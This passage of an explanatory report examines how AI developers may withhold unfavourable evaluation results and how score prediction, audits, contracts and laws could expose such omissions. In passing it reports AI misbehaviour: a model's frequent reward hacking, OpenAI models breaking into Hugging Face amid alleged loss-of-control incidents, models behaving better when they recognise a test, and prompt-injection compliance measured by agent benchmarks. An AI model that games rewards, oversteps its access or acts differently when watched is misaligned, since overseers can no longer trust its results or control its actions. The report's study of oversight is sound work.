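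The last figure overstates how well a reviewer could infer missing scores, because the calculation counts each revealed score as a prediction with zero error. The overstatement matters most for models with few scores.

| Model | Scores in the table | Median error, five revealed | Median error, ten revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Beta | 21 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 23 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5 | 67 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
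| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | 7.0 | 5.7 |

Grok 3 Beta has 21 scores. When ten are revealed, their errors are zero, so the median error is the smallest error on the 11 hidden scores. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have enough other scores that the zeros have little effect on the median, and their errors suggest that a reviewer who knows ten scores should expect to be off by about 4 to 6 points.

### A predicted score of 62

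A developer publishes ten scores for a new model but none on a benchmark where its rivals report 75. BenchPress predicts from the ten scores that the model would score 62 on that benchmark.

The 90% prediction interval, meant to contain the true score nine times out of ten, is typically about 27 points wide. Here it would run from 48.5 to 75.5. If errors in both directions are equally likely, the model has about a 1 in 20 chance of matching its rivals. BenchPress is also fairly good at ranking models. When two models' scores on a benchmark differ by at least five points, it puts them in the right order 92.1% of the time.

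The reviewer cannot use the prediction to establish the first finding, that a result is missing, because the prediction would be 62 whether or not the developer had run the test.

It is relevant to the second finding. If a result exists, it is probably below 75 and therefore unfavourable compared with those rivals. But the rivals also chose what to publish, and others may have withheld lower scores, so 75 may be an unfairly high standard. Even a score of 62 might be a large improvement on the developer's previous model.

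On the third finding, the prediction suggests a possible motive but is not evidence that the developer acted on it. A pattern across many benchmarks would be more suspicious. Suppose rivals report 20 benchmarks and the developer reports ten of them. If BenchPress predicted that the model would lead on most of the ten reported and trail on most of the ten omitted, chance would be a poor explanation. Even so, the developer could have made the same predictions and never run the tests on which it expected to do badly, in which case its choice of tests would be biased but it would have withheld no results.

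Predicting a missing score is most useful for deciding what to check next. A reviewer can ask the developer for the score or, with access to the model, run the benchmark, as Epoch AI did with GPQA.

### Results missing because they are bad

Suppose the developer did run the test and the model scored 40. BenchPress still predicts 62, because nothing in the ten published scores points to the problem. The developer has the most reason to hide a result that is unusually bad for the model, and the other scores cannot predict such a result. Withholding a score of 62 would have concealed little from anyone who could make the prediction.

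A model can score unexpectedly low on a benchmark, as Claude Opus 4.7 did when its score dropped sharply on MRCR, the long-text test. Had Anthropic not published that score, the model's general strength would have misled anyone trying to infer it, since BenchPress places Opus 4.7 among the five most capable models in its table. The median errors also reveal little about such cases. Zeng and Papailiopoulos used medians because a few large misses would dominate an average, but those misses matter most to a reviewer looking for concealed results.

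If true scores follow a bell curve around their predictions, a 27-point interval implies a standard deviation of about 8 points. If developers then hid every result more than 10 points below its prediction, they would hide roughly 11% of results, and those would average about 13.8 points below their predictions. In the example, the expected score for a hidden result would be about 48 instead of 62.

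Testing BenchPress on published scores would not reveal this. The 89% of results that developers published would average 1.6 points above the original predictions, and the predictions of a formula fitted only to those results would drift upwards. Researchers measure accuracy by hiding known scores and trying to recover them, so the results that developers withheld never enter the test. Scores from independent leaderboards help, because the developer cannot withhold them.

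The developer also chooses which scores go into the prediction. In the test on 27 new models, the researchers revealed scores at random. But a developer that publishes its ten most flattering scores makes the model look stronger overall, which raises the prediction for every benchmark it left out.

Statisticians call data "missing at random" if the chance of a gap may depend on information they have, but not on the missing value itself. For example, older models may lack scores on newer benchmarks, and an analyst who knows each model's age can allow for that. But if developers hide scores because they are low, the analyst would need the hidden scores to correct for the gaps.

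Smola, whose method makes this assumption, considers it unlikely to hold because a model's age, provider and popularity affect which benchmarks people run on it. Zeng and Papailiopoulos likewise acknowledge that their table overrepresents popular models and benchmarks, which violates the assumptions behind standard guarantees for methods like theirs. Neither paper estimates how many scores are missing because they were bad.

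Missing scores can be hard to predict from a sparse table even when no one has concealed results. Smola tested his own prediction method on an earlier BenchPress table of 83 models and 49 benchmarks. He measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average. With five well-chosen benchmarks, the estimated correlations implied an R² of 0.756, but the actual figure was −0.085, slightly worse than guessing the average. On the complete MMLU table, the expected figure was 0.921 and the actual figure was 0.920. Smola attributes the failure to the sparse table, in which too few models have scores on the same benchmarks for him to estimate the correlations well. His result shows that a method's own estimate of its accuracy can be far too high on data of this kind. It does not refute BenchPress, which uses a different method and a measure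 that is less sensitive to large misses.

Some newer methods try to allow for cases where a number's size affects whether it is missing. Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, trained a model called MatrixFormer on more than a million artificial tables, some of which had gaps of this kind. This could help if developers hide results in a similar way, but the researchers can check MatrixFormer's benchmark predictions only against published scores.

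To correct for concealment, a reviewer also has to know whether the developer ran the test. If the developer certainly ran it and follows the 10-point rule, the missing score averages 48. If only half of developers run the test, fewer than one in ten missing scores are hidden results, and models with missing scores would average about 61. A reviewer who cannot tell which case applies has no good reason to move far from the original prediction of 62.

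### The Rosetta Stone test

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* directly tests whether developers' choice of benchmarks makes models look better. If developers train for certain benchmarks or report the ones that flatter their models, the models should appear more capable on reported benchmarks than on ones developers ignore.

Researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind used 19 benchmarks released since the start of 2024. For nine of them, at least one of eight large developers had reported a score. None of the eight had reported a score on the other ten. The researchers estimated each model's capability twice, once from each group of benchmarks. On average, the estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher. The most advanced models have been improving by about 0.55 units a year, so the gap equals roughly two and a half months of progress.

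To test whether chance could explain the gap, the researchers randomly divided the benchmarks into two groups 100 times for each benchmark they used to fix the scale, and measured the gap between the groups each time. The p-value is the share of random divisions with a gap at least as large as the real one. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so all were above 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

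The result is some evidence against a large, industry-wide distortion. But the gap is in the direction that selective reporting would produce, and 19 benchmarks are too few to rule out a modest effect.

A more serious weakness is that a benchmark counted as reported if any of the eight developers had ever published a score on it. OSWorld and Terminal-Bench, two tests of AI agents, were in the reported group. If a developer had hidden a bad result on either one, the benchmark would still have counted as reported for that developer. Because the data also include Epoch AI's own tests and other outside results, a bad score that a developer left out could be in the reported group, where it would reduce the gap that the researchers were looking for.

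The test therefore compares benchmarks the industry publicises with those it ignores. It does not compare the results a particular developer published with those it withheld, so it could easily miss the omissions that concern a reviewer. Even a large gap would have been ambiguous, because developers may train harder for popular benchmarks and then report every result honestly.

A better test would treat each developer separately. Outsiders could run its models on the benchmarks that only its rivals reported, then compare the scores with predictions based on its published results. If the scores regularly fell further below predictions on the omitted benchmarks than on the published ones, that would be much better evidence of selection, though it would not show that the developer had run the omitted benchmarks itself.

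### Whether safety results are as predictable

Most of this evidence comes from capability tests. The Rosetta Stone collection has no benchmark of refusals or deception, and the BenchPress table has a single column labelled "Safety". When Zeng and Papailiopoulos looked for the closest match to each of 132 benchmarks, this column had the weakest, a correlation of 0.62 with the programming test HumanEval. The median across all the benchmarks was 0.97. Small samples inflate some of the high correlations. For example, two benchmarks with little in common had a correlation of 0.99 based on only five shared models. A single safety column is also too little evidence to establish whether missing safety results can be inferred from published ones.

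*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* compared how 53 models ranked on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks, grouped by what they are supposed to measure. Capability benchmarks tended to agree even across groups, so a knowledge test could predict a model's rank on a reasoning test about as well as another reasoning test could. Safety benchmarks often agreed only weakly, even within a group. The researchers suggest that benchmarks with the same label may define a concept such as bias differently.

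Results from benchmarks of AI agents are similarly inconsistent. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on three tests. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task a model completes, InjecAgent measures whether it follows malicious instructions hidden in its data, and R-Judge measures whether it can recognise unsafe behaviour in records of other agents' work. Llama 3.1 8B appeared safest on AgentHarm but was second worst on InjecAgent and worst at recognising harmless records in R-Judge. Its AgentHarm result may partly reflect limited capability, since a model that cannot finish a harmful task gets a good safety score.

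These correlations are unstable because they are based on few models. An early comparison of seven models suggested that those that did better on AgentHarm did worse at recognising harmless records (correlation −0.64). With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02, so a reviewer who had used the first figure to predict a missing safety score would have been relying on noise.

Some safety results predict each other. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test, after allowing for the models' general knowledge. Both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. The estimate comes from 19 models and is imprecise, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.97, but it suggests a published jailbreak score could help predict a missing score on a very similar test.

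Earlier research had found a stronger link between safety and capability. According to *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Ren and colleagues reported in 2024 that many safety benchmarks ranked models in much the same order as a general capability score. The two findings are compatible if some safety benchmarks mainly measure capability. BBQ is a likely example, because its accuracy score agreed more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. A reviewer might predict a missing BBQ score quite well from reasoning results and still learn little about the model's bias.

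Gray Swan's tracker also suggests that one safety result can predict another poorly. A reader who knew only that Google's models were the best at resisting prompt injection would have had no reason to expect Gemini 3.8 Flash's frequent reward hacking.

Results from tests of dangerous capabilities may be easier to predict than results from tests of behaviour, because capability tests measure skill. The hypothetical developer's coding and mathematics scores could be used to roughly estimate its unpublished cyberattack results. They would be much less useful for estimating how often its model deceives users, and its one published refusals score could be a poor predictor of the four it withheld.

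## What auditors may see and publish

Readers can only estimate a score that a developer left out, but an auditor with the developer's testing logs can look it up. Developers rarely let outsiders see those logs, and a contract may limit an auditor to the categories the developer has already declared. An auditor limited to coding and refusals, for example, would not see the results of any undeclared persuasion tests. Even an auditor who can see all the logs may have no right to publish what they contain.

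### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of leading AI companies. At each higher level, auditors see more and take less on trust. Miles Brundage used to lead policy research at OpenAI and now heads AVERI, the institute that tested a Google model inside a secure enclave.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What auditors can see | What they could detect |
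|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model, plus a little internal information about it | Glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of testing logs, records of computing use and decisions, staff interviews | Cherry-picked results in the areas they sample |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any system, process or decision, including internal messages about safety | Most concealment |
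| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections, with several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including selective disclosure to the auditors |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible but might become so during 2027 if companies and funders invested soon.

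The AAL descriptions imply what auditors could establish about selective reporting at each level, though they do not divide it into three findings. At AAL-1, auditors largely accept what the company tells them. They might learn that a result is missing if an internal document mentioned it, but a developer that wanted to hide the result could withhold the document.

AAL-2 is the first level at which auditors could be expected to establish the first two findings, because a testing log shows that a test took place and what the model scored. But auditors see only samples. If the hypothetical developer's log lists all 40 evaluations and an auditor draws ten at random, the auditor is almost certain to find at least one unpublished result, but has a 22% chance of missing all five deception evaluations and a 75% chance of missing any particular result. Decision records and interviews might also reveal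 why the developer left something out, if the people who know are willing to talk.

At AAL-3, auditors can follow a lead anywhere in the company. If someone wrote a message proposing to drop a test after seeing its score, the auditors would have a good chance of finding it. AAL-4 adds protection against a company that falsifies what it shows its auditors. But even a perfect log does not record motives, so the third finding would still depend on messages or testimony. A developer that decided in conversation to drop a test might leave no evidence of its reasons.

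Brundage and colleagues warn that a company may use many models at once, including internal research models and versions made for particular customers. An auditor who examines only the best-behaved model can reach a correct conclusion about it that misleads readers about the company. Restricting an audit to declared benchmark categories creates the same risk.

For the highest levels, they suggest that auditors could detect omissions by accounting for the company's computing power, to check for undisclosed systems, and by comparing its private documents with its public ones. If a company refused access without an adequate reason, auditors would draw an adverse inference, as they may in other industries. Refusing to hand over a log would then count against a developer in a way that not publishing a score does not, because the auditor would usually know that the log existed.

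### What audit reports leave out

Readers need to know how much the auditors saw, but few reports tell them. Staufer and colleagues examined 20 evaluation reports on leading models, published between 2023 and 2025 by developers and outside evaluators. Only three, all by developers, disclosed anything about how auditors were selected, their conflicts of interest or their contracts. Those details mostly concerned people hired to provide human scores for comparison, rather than the auditors.

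Seven of the 20 reports stated what resources the auditors had, such as access, computing power or time, and none did so comprehensively. The review scored disclosure, not the quality of the work, so some of the other 13 may describe excellent evaluations. But when a report doesn't state the auditors' resources and finds no problem, a reader cannot tell whether they searched the model thoroughly or only briefly.

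Governance documents did little to fill this gap. Of the 21 laws, standards and company policies in the review, eight called for disclosure of matters such as how auditors are selected and paid, and only two called for disclosure of what access and resources auditors have. The European Union's AI Act, together with a draft of its code of practice, was the only regulation of the two.

### The dispute over evaluators' reports

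In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that companies should have no "editorial control" over the main findings of outside evaluators. Within days OpenAI also endorsed "editorial independence" for them. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October that both companies had been seeking strict control over evaluators' publications as recently as 5 October. It relied on two unnamed people familiar with the talks, one of whom said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on.

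The talks concerned embedded evaluators, who work inside a company. The companies feared that these evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. But the information a company most wants to protect may also be what readers need to judge a model's risk.

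Anthropic told Reuters that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while establishing a working relationship with them. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text of reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

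Readers can ask about a disclosed redaction, but if Anthropic refused to approve a new firm's report, the public might never learn that the report existed. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, so what the evaluator can publish depends largely on what the company may call confidential.

A company can influence a report without vetoing it. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the incident at OpenAI's offices. They had planned to stay two days but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

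OpenAI redacted non-public information from METR and Redwood's report. METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. They also acknowledged that their worry about deterring developers from inviting investigators after serious incidents had shaped their judgement in drafting, editing and redacting. This unusually candid admission is evidence that dependence on a company's goodwill can affect a report, although it does not show that they suppressed a finding.

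More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed an open letter that sets out minimum conditions for outside evaluations. They want evaluators to control their own findings, have broad access to AI companies and be protected from retaliation.

### The terms of OpenAI's pilots

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The contracts provide considerably less than the "employee-level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators in September.

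Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released. They can also read a selection of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, which test for behaviour such as deception, and many transcripts of earlier runs. OpenAI must approve the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce accepts no payment and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

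Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI may request redactions, and the contract bars Transluce from publishing results on internal-only models. If Transluce found that one of these models often deceives its users, the public report would omit that finding. The omission would not be evidence that OpenAI had hidden the result for being bad, because the ban also covers good results. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, so someone outside the company's management will see them.

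Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, has six people and four months to assess AI safety at OpenAI. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. That promise addresses the third finding, but it is hard to enforce because a damaging document may also contain a real trade secret.

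A second term makes motive harder to establish. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The restriction protects OpenAI from rumour and misunderstanding. But employees are often the best source on why a company dropped a test, and Apollo would find their evidence the hardest to publish.

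Critics also object to the assessments' narrow scope. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, notes that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to people it has not approved in advance. thezvi adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

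Apollo's pilot resembles AAL-2 in length and the records it covers, but OpenAI has limited it to agreed claims, models and periods. Researchers at Nightingale think these limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). None of the pilots has yet produced a report, so it is too early to know how often OpenAI will use its powers to refuse or redact.

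### Selective reporting of audits

A developer can report audits as selectively as it reports benchmarks. Suppose a model has a serious problem and the developer hires four auditors, each with an independent 50% chance of finding it. There is a 94% chance that at least one misses it. If the developer can publish that auditor's report and keep the others confidential, readers will see an honest audit and wrongly conclude that the model has no serious problem.

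Developers often decide how outsiders' findings reach the public. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said it reports such findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to decide what is relevant. An audit may also give the company time to fix a problem before publication, which is good for safety but can leave readers unaware that the first result was bad.

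Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. A public register would also help if developers had to enter each audit before work began. Readers could then see if a developer had commissioned four audits and published only one. Canada's government favours openness by default. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators disclose enough for others to judge an evaluation's quality and limits and, where feasible, repeat it.

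### What the law makes reviewable

A law can give outsiders rights that a developer cannot remove from a contract. Three US states and the European Union have passed laws that relate to unpublished results, but none requires a developer to publish a complete list of its evaluations.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who sets the scope | Access to unpublished results |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The developer's own framework, within the law's definition of catastrophic risk | Public summaries of risk assessments |
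| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Largely the developer's own framework | Incident reports to the state, but no independent audit |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | The law requires a compliance audit | Independent auditors, with a summary for the public |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force, with enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026 | The code names four risks, and developers must look for others | The European Commission can demand documents and test models |

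SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, to summarise their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a specified kind. The hypothetical developer's cyberattack tests might address such a risk, but its persuasion tests probably would not.

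SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A summary that omitted an alarming result could break the law, but a regulator could act only after learning of the result. Developers may redact trade secrets and security information if they describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but a model's deception of its developer does not count if it occurs only in a test designed to provoke deception.

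New York's law is similar. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has opened registration and that developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A developer can meet both requirements without revealing which evaluations it ran.

Illinois goes further. According to MINT Research, from 1 January 2028 developers above the same revenue threshold must commission annual independent compliance audits and publish summaries. A compliance audit checks whether a company has followed a set of rules. Where those rules come from the developer's own framework, the developer still influences what the auditor examines. The public will see only a summary, so an auditor could find an unpublished result without readers learning of it.

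The EU's code of practice has the broadest list of compulsory subjects. Developers that sign it must assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, which would cover most of the hypothetical developer's three undeclared categories. They must also report their assessments to the Commission's AI Office and, with some exceptions, use independent evaluators. Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act lets the Commission demand any developer's evaluation results or appoint experts to test the model. These powers could help establish that a developer has left out an unfavourable result, though the public might see only a summary.

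The White House agreement on independent testing imposes no legal duty. President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it in late September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that each company agreed to have an external auditor or evaluator check its safeguards and an independent committee of its board receive the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the agreement doesn't name a common auditor or specify a testing method. The agreement has had some effect, since OpenAI cites its November pilots as support for its commitments under it, but each company still negotiates its own terms.

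In a lawsuit, a court can order a company to produce records that no auditor has seen. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Lawsuits are slow, however, and usually start only after something has gone wrong.

### Protection for whistleblowers

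An insider can point a reviewer to a result that no contract or summary mentions, but may be fired for doing so. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

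An outside auditor is not on that list, so an employee who told one about four unpublished refusals results might have no protection under SB 53. New York and Illinois have general whistleblower laws that cover reports to public bodies about suspected breaches of law or substantial dangers to public safety. Those laws probably wouldn't protect an employee who revealed only that a developer had dropped a poor coding score.

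The EU's Whistleblower Directive covers breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors and former workers as well as current employees, and it protects some disclosures to the public, for example when the authorities have failed to act. But it only protects people who report a breach of the law, and selective reporting does not always break the law.

OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's report on Hugging Face. The stated reason was that they had inappropriately shared information during an outside safety collaboration. thezvi takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified, but thinks they may discourage other employees from speaking to assessors. A clear rule about what employees may tell an auditor would protect developers and their employees better than leaving each employee to guess.

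### Reasons to limit access

Developers have good reasons to restrict what outsiders see. Some test details are dangerous to reveal, and a stolen copy of a model's weights could let someone run it without safeguards. Privacy law and export controls may also prevent a company from showing some material to some auditors. Other industries manage similar risks by having auditors work on site, use monitored devices or each see only part of the material. These measures limit leaks without restricting the audit to subjects the company has chosen.

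Evaluators also have secrets, such as unused test questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods protect evaluators' privacy particularly badly. Secure enclaves can protect both sides by keeping one agreed test confidential, but they do not reveal which other tests the developer ran.

Trade secrets are a stronger reason to limit publication than to limit what an auditor sees. An auditor looking for missing results mainly needs the run log, which reveals much less than source code or training data. The auditor does not need to publish the log. An auditor who also wants to establish motive will need more sensitive records, such as internal messages.

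Cost is a serious objection for small companies but a weak one for the largest. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost 0.2% of revenue. That price excludes employees' time and any delay to a release, and Brundage and colleagues stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

The shortage of competent auditors may be harder to overcome. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to make test results informative about other settings. More access can also give auditors more material than they can read. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR and Redwood had to delegate much of their Hugging Face analysis to AI agents, and Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, found that the agents'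 work often missed key details or was wrong and overconfident.

Apollo Research (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the weakness of current tests. Some models can recognise a test and behave better during it, so evaluators need to examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers, which requires deeper access and greater skill. Checking for selective reporting is simpler. An auditor who cannot judge whether a model is safe can still compare a log of 40 evaluations with a system card that reports 12.
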